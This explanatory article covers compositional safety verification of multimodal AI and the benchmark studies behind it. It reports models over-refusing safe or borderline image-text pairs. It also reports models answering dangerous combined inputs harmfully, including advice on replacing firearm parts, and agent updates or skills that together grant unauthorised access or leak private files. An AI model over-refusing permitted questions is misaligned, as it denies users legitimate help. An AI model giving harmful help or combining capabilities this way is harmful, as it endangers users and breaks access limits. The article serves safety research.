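# Compositional verification of multimodal AI systems

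## What does it mean to verify a multimodal system part by part?

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of input, or modality. A chatbot that answers questions about photographs receives text and images, and a self-driving car receives camera images, radar echoes and laser distance measurements (lidar). *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Liang, Zadeh and Morency, 2022) places modalities on a spectrum from raw sensor signals, such as a sound recording, to abstractions, such as a list of detected objects.

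Compositional verification means proving properties of a system's parts and then deriving a property of the whole from them. Computer scientists have worked on the method for about half a century, mostly for ordinary programs and control systems. It is harder to apply to multimodal AI because the meaning of one input often depends on another. For example, the meaning of "press this one" depends on the photograph that accompanies it.

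### Proofs, specifications and contracts

Verifying a system means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone chose to run. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish the formal guarantees that verification provides from the empirical evidence that testing provides. They also want each to inform the other, since a failed test can expose a wrong assumption in a proof.

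A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or never do. A sorting program can be specified in a line or two, but an image classifier is much harder to specify. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. People therefore specify something narrower, such as robustness, meaning that small changes to a given picture do not change its label. Robustness is worth proving, but a network can be provably robust around a picture that it labels wrongly.

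A component is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a controller that works the brakes or an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers). A contract for a component is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about its inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a run of the system satisfies the contract exactly when A implies G on that run. So if A is the assumption that it is daytime, every run at night satisfies the contract, whatever the component outputs.

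Now take a car with two components in a row. The encoder estimates the position of an obstacle, and its contract guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m, assuming daylight. The controller brakes according to that estimate, and its contract guarantees that there is no collision, assuming an error of at most 1 m. The proof has three links:

- daylight implies an error of at most 0.5 m (a proof about the encoder alone);
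- an error of at most 0.5 m is also an error of at most 1 m (arithmetic);
- an error of at most 1 m implies no collision (a proof about the controller alone).

The two contracts together therefore show that the car will not collide in daylight, and nobody had to analyse the encoder and the controller as one object. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in its simplest form. The spare half metre is useful because a new encoder with an error of 0.8 m can be used with the same controller without further proof. If the new encoder had an error of 1.2 m, the car might still be safe, but the two contracts would no longer show that.

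Many systems contain loops, in which two components are each part of the other's environment. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives a rule for two such components, A and B. If A guarantees p when its environment delivers q, and B guarantees q when its environment delivers p, then A and B together guarantee both p and q "under various technical conditions". Some condition is necessary because "p if q" and "q if p" are both true when p and q are both false.

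When each component's guarantee depends on the other's, reasoning forward in time usually resolves the circularity. *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cruise controller that picks a target speed and an actuator that changes the car's actual speed. The controller assumes a current speed between 0 and a maximum V, and guarantees a target in the same range. The actuator assumes a target in that range and guarantees an actual speed in it. The car starts at rest, so both assumptions hold at first, and after that each component keeps the other's assumption true.

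A part-by-part guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions it starts from. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe an assumption as the bridge between a proof about a model and a fact about the deployed machine. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. The assumptions about sensing and perception, which matter most in a multimodal system, were often underspecified.

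### Why engineers want proofs about parts

The main reason to verify a system part by part is the size of the whole. Zheng and colleagues regard a faithful model of a complete vehicle or robot with learned parts as generally intractable to build and verify in one piece. In the setting Müller and colleagues study, n components may carry out their control steps in any order, so a direct proof about the assembled system has to cover n! orderings, which is 120 for five components and more than 3.6 million for ten. Their component proofs cover all the orderings at once.

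Engineers can also reuse a component proof. In the cruise-control example, V is a symbol rather than a number, so one proof covers a family of cars. The proofs also carry over to arbitrarily large systems, as long as connected components are compatible.

Updates are perhaps the most pressing reason to verify an AI system part by part, because developers often replace learned components. According to Zheng and colleagues, a new version of a component doesn't require a new proof of the whole system if it meets the same contracts and preserves the information that later components depend on, such as an estimate of its own uncertainty. There is also a commercial reason. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) want contracts to support independent development, so that if each supplier's part meets its own subcontract, the assembled product meets the contract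 for the whole.

### Intended and unintended interactions

Aviation regulators have been wary of part-by-part verification. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Rushby's explanation is that when a property that should always hold fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction among components, and a regulator can look for such interactions only in a specific system.

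Some unexpected interactions between components happen through a pathway that nobody anticipated, as when a faulty program writes into another program's memory. The remedy is partitioning, which uses operating systems and networks to keep programs on shared hardware as separate as if each had its own computer. Other interactions happen through a pathway that the designers intended, but the behaviour along it is unexpected. Partitioning does not help with those, because the system needs the pathway.

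Rushby illustrates how hard some failures are to foresee with a self-checking pair. Two identical processors perform the same calculation f on the same input x, and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. An automated search for counterexamples found a failure that occurs even when both processors work correctly. The part that distributes the input, which may be as simple as a solder joint that lowers the voltage, delivers a wrong value y to one processor and a different wrong value z to the other. If f(y) equals f(z), the results agree and the checker passes on a wrong answer. Designers who know of this case can prevent it by also sending the inputs to the checker.

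Multimodal models are designed to let information pass between modalities. A model that answers questions about a picture has to let the question affect what information it extracts from the picture, so no partition can separate the two. Verification must instead rely on contracts, which state what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

Contracts come from programming. Floyd and Hoare reasoned about programs with triples {P} C {Q}, which mean that if P holds before command C runs, Q holds after it. Triples chain like the encoder and the controller above, provided nothing else changes the program's variables in the meantime. For programs that run in parallel and share variables, Owicki and Gries proved each process correct alone and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*,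 objected that this final check can invalidate finished work.

Jones had already brought interference between parallel tasks into program design with *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981). The 1983 paper's method gives each process a rely-condition, which limits the changes other processes may make, and a guarantee-condition, which limits its own. In one example, several tasks search a list for the lowest position with some property and share a variable t that holds the best position so far. Each task relies on t never rising and guarantees that it will only lower t. Before anyone develops the tasks separately, the designer must show that every task's guarantee is at least as strong as the others' rely-conditions. A component with a weaker rely-condition or a stronger guarantee than the specification requires is always acceptable, so the 0.5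 m encoder works with the controller that needs 1 m.

Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, worked on modular reasoning in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always or eventually. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, gave a proof rule for composing assumption/guarantee specifications. They insisted that deducing anything useful about a system requires specifying its environment, since a sufficiently hostile environment will make any system fail. Meanwhile, Bertrand Meyer had popularised "design by contract" among software engineers. For embedded systems, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) modelled contracts mathematically in the European project SPEEDS. The 2018 monograph by Benveniste and colleagues reduced the many later variants to a common core, in which a contract is a set of correct implementations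 together with a set of legal environments.

### Where the modalities meet

Fusion is the step at which a system combines information from several modalities. Papers use the common names for types of fusion inconsistently. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses "early fusion" to mean merging raw or low-level features before any separate processing, whereas *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) uses it to mean merging already processed features before they enter the language model. Examining the operation itself, and where it allows a boundary between components, is safer than relying on its name.

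A designer can concatenate the raw inputs from two modalities and feed them to a single network. The network then has no boundary between the modalities, so the smallest component that a contract can describe takes both inputs, and any proof about that component is about pairs of inputs.

With cross-attention, separate encoders first turn each modality into vectors, and the vectors from one modality then determine how much weight the vectors from the other receive. Liang and colleagues write the general form of such a unit as x ⊙ h(y), where weights computed from y multiply x entry by entry. The system can be divided after each encoder, so one can prove things about the image encoder without mentioning text. The fusion step still has two inputs, though, and its contract needs care. In Müller and colleagues' framework, the assumption about one input may not mention any other input. This restriction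 is convenient when the inputs are speeds, but for a picture and its caption it rules out the assumption that the caption describes the picture.

A multimodal system is easiest to verify when one network scores the image, another scores the text, and the system adds the two scores. Because the modalities stay separate until the addition, their bounds can be added too. If the image score can move by at most 0.3 and the text score by at most 0.2, the total can move by at most 0.5. However, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* notes that such a system loses fine-grained correlations between the modalities.

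### The interaction term

The difference between adding scores and everything else has an exact form. Let f(x, y) be a number that a model computes from two inputs, for instance its score for one particular answer. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of text and images additive if f is a function of the text plus a function of the image, and interactive otherwise. Cross-modal interaction is the part of the response that no such sum can reproduce. To detect it, change x to x′ and y to y′, separately and together, and compute the mixed difference

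D = f(x′, y′) − f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) + f(x, y).

*Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) applies this four-point contrast to trained networks, and *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) shows that a nonzero value indicates a non-additive interaction. For smooth functions, *MultiViz* (2022) uses a derivative version, in which x and y interact if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is nonzero somewhere. The four-point contrast doesn't require derivatives, so x and y can be whole sentences and images.

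D is zero for every choice of x, x′, y and y′ exactly when f is a sum of one function of x and one of y. In one direction, put f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) into the formula, and each of g(x′), g(x), h(y′) and h(y) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the other direction, suppose that D is always zero and pick any fixed reference inputs x₀ and y₀. Setting D = 0 for the change from (x₀, y₀) to (x, y) gives

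f(x, y) = f(x, y₀) + [f(x₀, y) − f(x₀, y₀)].

The first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so f is a sum of the required kind.

If x goes from 1 to 2 and y from 1 to 3, then f = 2x + 3y gives D = 13 − 7 − 11 + 5 = 0, while f = xy gives D = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. In general, D = (x′ − x)(y′ − y) for f = xy. D also depends on which number f stands for. If x and y are each 0 or 1 and an alarm sounds when x + y exceeds 1.5, the sum is additive but the alarm is not. The alarm sounds only when both inputs are 1, so its D is 1.

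A model's wiring does not determine how large D is. Hessel and Lee point out that a linear model on joined inputs is still additive, even though it combines them at the first step. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) compared four networks that predict brain cancer survival, and the one with cross-attention had the lowest measured interaction, about 3 percent against nearly 5 percent for a plain network. These figures are averages over patients, but a proof needs a limit on the largest value D can take, which a small average does not provide.

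Rearranging the definition of D gives an identity that holds for every f:

f(x′, y′) − f(x, y) = [f(x′, y) − f(x, y)] + [f(x, y′) − f(x, y)] + D.

The effect of changing both inputs equals the effect of changing x alone, plus the effect of changing y alone, plus the mixed difference. For f = xy in the example above, this gives 5 = 1 + 2 + 2.

Suppose one proof shows that changing the image alone moves a score by at most 0.3, and another shows that changing the text alone moves it by at most 0.2. Changing both can then move the score by as much as 0.5 plus the size of D, where D is the difference between the effect of the joint change and the sum of the two separate effects. Neither proof bounds D, because D depends on f(x′, y′), the score for the new image with the new text, and neither proof covers that pair. Both proofs would remain correct whatever that score was, so a system can be unsafe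 even when each part is safe.

Proving the image bound for every permitted text, instead of only the original one, closes the gap. Changing the text first then moves the score by at most 0.2, and changing the image second moves it by at most 0.3 whatever the new text is, so the total change is at most 0.5. But this stronger image bound covers pairs of inputs, so proving it, by hand or with a neural network verifier (a program that computes such bounds), requires reasoning about both modalities at once.

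## Why can parts that are each safe form an unsafe whole?

The mixed difference shows why separate bounds on a score cannot simply be added. The same problem is easier to see with yes-or-no judgements. Suppose two filters protect an assistant that answers questions about photographs. One filter checks only the photograph, the other checks only the question, and the assistant answers when both accept. Users send either of two photographs with either of two questions, and only one of the four combinations is harmful.

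| | "How do I clean a sink with this?" | "How much of this should I drink?" |
|---|---|---|
| Glass of water | safe | safe |
| Bottle of bleach | safe | harmful |

Neither the photograph of bleach nor the question about drinking is harmful in itself, so it is not obvious which filter should refuse what.

### Separate filters accept rectangles

If the image filter accepts a set A of photographs and the text filter accepts a set B of questions, the assistant answers every accepted question about every accepted photograph, which is the set of pairs A × B. Such a set is called a rectangle because it fills a rectangular block of the table when the rows and columns are suitably reordered. If a rectangle contains the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), it also contains the swapped pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y).

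Two filters that each check one part of a pair cannot accept exactly the three safe pairs in the table. The safe pairs include water with the drinking question and bleach with the cleaning question, so filters that accept both must also accept bleach with the drinking question, which is unsafe.

Conversely, suppose a set of safe pairs passes the swap test. Let A be the photographs that occur in at least one safe pair, and B the questions that do. Any x in A is safe with some question and any y in B is safe with some photograph, so by swapping, (x, y) is safe too. The safe set is then exactly A × B, so two separate filters are enough.

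Each filter in the example can accept any subset of its two inputs, which gives 16 combinations of filters. Four are worth considering, because each of the other twelve answers at most one safe pair.

| Image filter refuses | Text filter refuses | Safe pairs answered | Harmful pair answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 3 of 3 | yes |
| bleach | nothing | 2 of 3 | no |
| nothing | drinking question | 2 of 3 | no |
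| bleach | drinking question | 1 of 3 | no |

The last row shows the result when two teams work without talking to each other. The image team refuses the bleach photograph because some question would make it dangerous, and the text team refuses the drinking question because some photograph would make it dangerous. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same table for two cooperating agents that each choose action 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever its teammate does, both must choose 0. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can choose freely, which makes (1, 0), the pair with the highest reward, available again.

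The permitted set is still a rectangle, so the team gives up (0, 1). The agents lose nothing by this, because they choose their own actions and need only the best pair. A filter can't choose what users send, so excluding a safe pair means blocking someone's legitimate question.

The loss can be much larger than one pair in three. Suppose there are photographs of ten medicines and ten messages of the form "I'm allergic to [drug], can I take what's in the picture?", each naming a different one of those medicines. A pair is harmful only when the medicine and the allergy match, so 10 of the 100 pairs are harmful and 90 are safe. To block every harmful pair, the filters must reject the photograph, the message or both for each medicine. If they accept a photographs and b messages, then a + b is at most 10, so they let through at most 5 × 5 = 25 pairs and refuse at least 65 of the 90 safe ones.

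Filters that return scores do somewhat better than filters that return verdicts. If bleach and the drinking question each get a risk of 1, the other inputs get 0, and the assistant refuses when the total exceeds 1.5, it answers exactly the three safe pairs. But no such scores exist for the medicines. For any two drugs, the two matching pairs use the same four inputs as the two mismatched pairs, so the combined score of the matching pairs equals that of the mismatched pairs. The matching pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the mismatched pairs are both at or below it. The medicines require a check that takes the photograph and the message together.

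### Spera's counterexample

Spera (2026) proves a similar result for software agents that combine tools, in *Capability Safety as Datalog* and an earlier 2026 paper. The model is a hypergraph, a graph whose arrows can start from several points at once. Its points are capabilities, such as being able to read files, and its arrows are rules. A rule (S, T) applies only when every capability in S is present, and it then adds every capability in T.

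The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that A eventually leads to. The computation starts with A, applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. With n capabilities, this takes at most n rounds. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capabilities.

The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and f is forbidden. Its only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. For instance, u₁ could be reading private files, u₂ sending data over the internet, and f leaking private files.

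- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. So {u₁} is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also needs u₁. So {u₂} is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, because the rule fires. So the union is unsafe.

An ordinary directed graph cannot show that reaching f requires both u₁ and u₂. Each arrow starts from one point, so any path to f starts from a single capability, which belongs to one component or the other. In such a graph, if neither component can reach f alone, the two together can't reach it either. An engineer could instead draw a graph with one point for each set of capabilities and an arrow from {u₁, u₂} to {u₁, u₂, f}. But for n capabilities that graph has 2ⁿ points, and drawing it means examining the combinations one by one.

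Checking pairs is not enough either. If the only rule requires u₁, u₂ and u₃ together, every pair of capabilities is safe but the three together are not. A system that takes images, sound and text could fail this way even after passing every test on pairs of modalities.

The model covers only one kind of interaction. Spera shows that in it, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. Multimodal systems often break this rule, and designers rely on this. For example, a car that drives through fog using only its camera may be unsafe, and adding a radar may make it safe.

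### How hard it is to find the dangerous combinations

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe when any one of them is removed. A group of components is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include such a set, so a complete list of minimal unsafe sets would be enough to determine whether any combination of components is safe.

There is a fast way to decide whether a given set of capabilities is minimal unsafe. Because adding capabilities never restores safety, we only need to compute the closure of the whole set and then the closure after removing each member in turn. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 closures, each of which is quick to compute. Spera mistakenly states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP.

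Finding the unsafe sets can be hard. Suppose components can start only with certain basic capabilities, sorted into groups that may overlap. Any member of a group produces that group's token, and all the tokens together produce f. A set of basic capabilities is then unsafe exactly when it contains at least one member of every group. Computer scientists call such a set a hitting set. According to the survey *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016), Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether there is a hitting set with at most k members is NP-complete. There can also be very many minimal hitting sets. If the groups are n separate pairs, a minimal hitting set contains exactly one member of each pair, so there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a billion for 30 pairs.

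The best known algorithm, which Fredman and Khachiyan published in 1996, comes close to running in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list, but does not achieve it. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) credits Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa with a proof that no algorithm can achieve it, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. These are worst cases, and a system with a few short rules may be easy to analyse.

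### How often it happens

A three-point example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Spera found joint dependencies, steps that need several capabilities at once, in 42.6 percent of 900 traces of software agents using tools (95 percent interval 39.4 to 45.8). An automatic rule identified many of them, and its error rate against an independent standard is unknown. The traces are also sequences of software calls, so the figure can't be applied to images and text. Joint dependencies are usually harmless. For example, a tool that books flights needs both a date and a destination. The figure suggests that rules with several preconditions are common, but not that they often lead to anything forbidden.

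Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, make the same point about the theorem and search for dangerous pairs among skills, add-ons that give a coding assistant new abilities. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 on their own matched none of ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and when a scanner merged the capabilities of each pair, 22.25 percent matched a forbidden combination. After people audited a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that about 18 percent of the matches were real risks (interval 11 to 27 percent) and the rest were false alarms. That still leaves thousands of risky pairs that inspecting skills one at a time would miss, although a pair does harm only if the assistant actually combines the two skills in the risky way.

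*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. It compares four versions of an agent: with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. These are the four terms of the mixed difference, so if harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, a failure that appears only with both updates gives D = 1. In one illustration, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised people, while an update to memory adds a bank account that the group may use. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

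Combining two updates sometimes caused a failure even when the original agent and each update alone were safe. This happened in 22 of 157 such pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The third rate is low partly because that benchmark used a broader selection of pairs, so none of the three is a general failure rate. Zhang and colleagues also found failures that needed three updates, in 15 of 138 cases and 3 of 578, after checking that each update and each pair was safe. None of these updates was designed as an attack.

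### What the theorem rules out

The logic behind the counterexample is old. Spera acknowledges that its rules correspond to Horn clauses, which are if-then statements with several conditions and one conclusion. In Datalog, a database language built from such clauses, the counterexample is a single rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q". Spera also acknowledges that Petri nets, a long-established notation for concurrent processes, have joint preconditions. Security researchers had encountered the problem too. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough's result that connecting two systems can destroy non-interference, a property that keeps secret activity from affecting what outsiders see.

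The theorem shows that two components can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Testing an image encoder and a language model separately is therefore not enough to conclude that the combined product is safe. The theorem does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning, which never allowed inferring the safety of the whole just from the safety of each part.

We can write the safety of {u₁} as a contract in which the file reader guarantees that f is never reached, assuming that nothing else in the system provides u₂. Calling the file reader "safe on its own" leaves out this assumption. The network component does provide u₂, so an engineer who compares the two contracts finds that they are incompatible and stops the proof before reaching a false conclusion. A proof can succeed if the network component instead guarantees that it will never send anything while private files are open, because that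 guarantee covers the combination of the two capabilities.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the everyday example of an agent that issues refunds. A policy service must supply valid information about what the agent may refund, and the agent guarantees to stay within that limit. Because the guarantee refers to whatever limit the service supplies, the limit can differ from one customer to the next.

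The same approach recovers the safe pairs that separate filters rejected. If the image component passes the text component one bit indicating whether the object is poisonous, the text component can refuse the drinking question only for poisonous objects, and the assistant answers exactly the three safe pairs. The ten medicines need four bits. Three bits allow only eight different messages, so at least two medicines would share one, and the text component would treat them alike even though they are dangerous for different patients. In both cases, the proof then also depends on the image component recognising the object correctly.

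### The price of a joint condition

Someone has to specify the condition that the contracts mention. Rushby saw this as the practical weakness of assume-guarantee reasoning, because when two teams develop components in ignorance of each other, their assumptions and guarantees match only through luck or "unusual prescience." One remedy is to design a component first and then calculate the weakest environment in which it still works. Learning algorithms can do this when the component is a concrete state machine, and model checking can help people do it for more abstract designs. For the question "How much of this should I drink?", the weakest environment is the set of all photographs of things that are safe to drink, which is about as hard to specify precisely as the set of pictures that show a dog.

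Researchers have written down some joint conditions for software agents. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper on agents that use tools, singles out the combination of untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside. Its shield represents unsafe combinations as hypergraph arrows and repairs tool calls that would complete one. On benchmarks, the shield cut the success rate of attacks from 27.03 percent to 1.18 percent, but this does not show that the shield protects against combinations missing from its list. The study of skills has the same limitation, because it counts a pair as safe if it matches none of the ten forbidden combinations.

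The number of combinations to check grows quickly. If an agent has three kinds of component with n stored items each, Zhang and colleagues count 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two kinds. That is 1,300 for ten items of each kind and more than a million for a hundred, where one more item adds another 10,200. Their monitor avoids most of this work by using a language model to predict which items might interact, then checking those combinations as the agent runs. Failure rates with the monitor were at most 1.27 percent, but it cannot guarantee safety because the language model can miss an interaction.

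*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, recommends an assume-guarantee contract for each agent but finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems part by part. An agent's contract can at least name the messages and tool calls that agents exchange. For a photograph and a question, the contract would need a condition on what the two mean together. People have mostly recorded that condition as examples, in benchmarks of harmless inputs that become harmful in combination.

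## How often do vision-language models fail on combinations of harmless inputs?

Vision-language models take images and text and respond in text. An early benchmark, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), tests how they respond when a harmless picture and a harmless request are dangerous together. One of its outdoor-safety cases involves flying a kite near power lines. A photograph of power lines and a request for help with flying a kite are each harmless, but a safe answer to the two together has to include a warning.

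The researchers wrote 167 cases by hand. They either thought of a dangerous situation and searched for a suitable picture, or took an everyday picture from social media and wrote a request that would make it risky. They also made cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o by asking it to propose requests for 2,000 photographs. It declined many and produced 1,019. An automatic check removed requests that were unsafe even without the picture, which left 964, and human reviewers kept 102 of those.

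The whole team had to agree on every case. Commercial safety filters for GPT-4V and Gemini rated about 95 and 96 percent of the inputs as harmless. Two independent researchers then chose which of two reference answers was safe for each handwritten case, and disagreed with the benchmark on only 1.8 percent.

Human judges rated 15 models' answers to the handwritten cases. GPT-4V did best, with 53.29 percent of its answers rated safe, and the median for the other models was 23.65 percent. Because every pair in the benchmark is dangerous, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The judges therefore also rated whether answers were useful, and GPT-4V often refused without giving helpful advice.

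The scores depend on how people choose the pairs of pictures and requests. According to an automatic judge, Gemini 1.5 answered 74.51 percent of the AI-assisted cases safely but only 52.10 percent of the handwritten ones. These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, where most pairs are harmless.

### Judging the pair as a whole

A benchmark also needs safe pairs to distinguish good judgement from general caution. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written requests. Annotators rated each photograph, request and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline cases include educational questions about a harmful topic.

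The models chose the right label about 90 percent of the time when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When only the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent, depending on the model. Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33 percent of the time.

The models also made the opposite mistake, labeling safe and borderline pairs too severely when either input looked unsafe. One would expect both mistakes from a system that evaluates each input separately, like the two filters in the bleach example.

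Changing Gemini 1.5's instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When Palaskar and colleagues told the model to be harmless, it refused 90.8 percent of unsafe pairs but also 62.4 percent of borderline pairs, which it should have answered. When they told it to be helpful, it refused only 10.4 percent of borderline pairs but also only 53.9 percent of unsafe ones.

A simpler test only required models to classify each pair as safe or unsafe. Of the seventeen models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 score, 74.6 (F1 penalises both missed hazards and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Human annotators scored 91, but that score is slightly inflated because the correct label was a majority vote that included each annotator's own.

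Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *CSR-Bench* that a model can behave safely by relying on shortcuts within one modality instead of on what the image and text mean together. A model that refuses whenever it finds an alarming word may do well on many tests, but it cannot recognise a dangerous image-text pair that contains no such word.

### Models that produce images

Some models can also generate and edit pictures, which creates more ways to combine harmless inputs. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 6,802 cases across seven tasks. They adapted descriptions of unsafe outcomes to several tasks each, changing the form of the input but keeping the intended outcome the same. Three AI judges rated the results, and their average ratings correlated closely with human annotators' ratings (r = 0.962).

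The table gives the percentage of cases in which two commercial models produced harmful output.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 6.2 | 36.4 |
| Image to text | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| Multimodal understanding (text output) | 12.7 | 36.0 |
| Text to image | 26.4 | 44.0 |
| Editing an image | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Combining several images | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Editing an image over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 |

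GPT-5's failure rate averages 8.1 percent on the three tasks with text output and 30.4 percent on the four with image output. The average for combining images and editing over several turns is 33 percent. The image tasks share one set of 781 outcomes and the text tasks share another of 1,226, so the choice of outcomes may explain part of the gap.

Comparisons within each group are better controlled. For the same intended outcomes, GPT-5's rate was 26.4 percent when the request was only text and 34.8 percent when it was spread over several images and an instruction. Gemini 2.5's rate showed no such rise for combined images, but it did rise for editing.

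Some open models, by contrast, produced harmful images less often in cases with several images than in text-to-image cases. OmniGen2's rate, for instance, was 26.1 percent with several images and 55.8 percent for text-to-image. The lower rate may reflect difficulty following complicated instructions rather than safer handling of combinations. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so the table does not show how today's best models perform.

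### Does safety training in text carry over to images?

Most vision-language models convert a picture into vectors that a language model processes along with the text. If safety training on text alone were enough, developers could use the plentiful text they already have and would not need new training data for every modality.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that training on text alone is enough to defend vision-language models against attacks that combine images and text. They used unlearning, which here means training a model to make harmful responses less likely while keeping its other behaviour the same. They changed only the language model inside two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. On two collections of these attacks, the rate of harmful responses fell from between 37 and 76 percent to less than 8 percent. Training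 took a little over two hours, compared with about 14 hours for the methods that used images.

However, their test sets were collections of attacks, not pairs of harmless inputs. This matters because, as *VLSBench* (2024) explains, the text of the request in many older benchmarks already reveals the harm, so a model can refuse without understanding how the picture and text fit together. Simple fine-tuning on text was therefore enough to do well on those benchmarks. VLSBench removes these giveaways from the text, so a model has to use the picture.

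*MSTS* (2025) contains 400 unsafe prompts that combine an image with text. It also tested two models on text-only versions with the same meaning. The models misunderstood the prompts more often, and answered unsafely more often, when part of the meaning was in the image.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies two input patterns. In one, harmless text comes with an unsafe image, such as a picture of a weapon. In the other, the text and image are both harmless, but together they imply something harmful. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3 percent of requests when the harm was explicit in the text, but to 53.3 percent when the harm depended on the image.

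The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on HoliSafe, a benchmark that includes all four combinations of harmful and harmless inputs that lead to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers with and without their proposed remedy.

| Text | Image | Original model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | 27.07 | 5.91 |
| harmful | harmless | 33.25 | 8.00 |
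| harmless | harmless | 56.68 | 19.35 |
| harmless | harmful | 92.48 | 64.47 |

The model did much better when the text was harmful, even if the image was harmless. It did worst when an unsafe image was paired with harmless text, with or without the remedy. The rows contain different requests, so they are not a controlled comparison.

The remedy uses what the model learned from text. Xiao and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on harmful text that it refused and on dangerous image-text pairs that it answered. The average difference between the two is a vector, which they adjusted to affect harmless requests as little as possible and then added to one layer of the model while it ran. They did not change the model's weights.

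On *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, this reduced the share of unsafe answers from 46.70 to 19.76 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.86 to 23.35 percent for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18 to 69.88 percent, so the models were not simply refusing more.

The remedy's results on VLSBench were even better: only 1.47 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were unsafe. But the researchers used 300 examples from VLSBench to construct the vector, so the results on *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* are a fairer test of how well the vector generalises. Similarly, they used MM-Vet, a benchmark of general ability, both to adjust the vector and to check that the model remained useful. The model's scores on two other benchmarks of ability changed little.

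Text training therefore seems to give a model a refusal mechanism that also works for pictures, but dangerous combinations of harmless inputs often fail to trigger it. Even with the remedy, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to about one in five dangerous pairs on *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*.

### Missing a hazard and misjudging it

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 for each of the two input patterns. In 37 percent of the answers, the model appeared to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63 percent, it responded to that part but did not treat it as a safety problem. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on replacing its parts.

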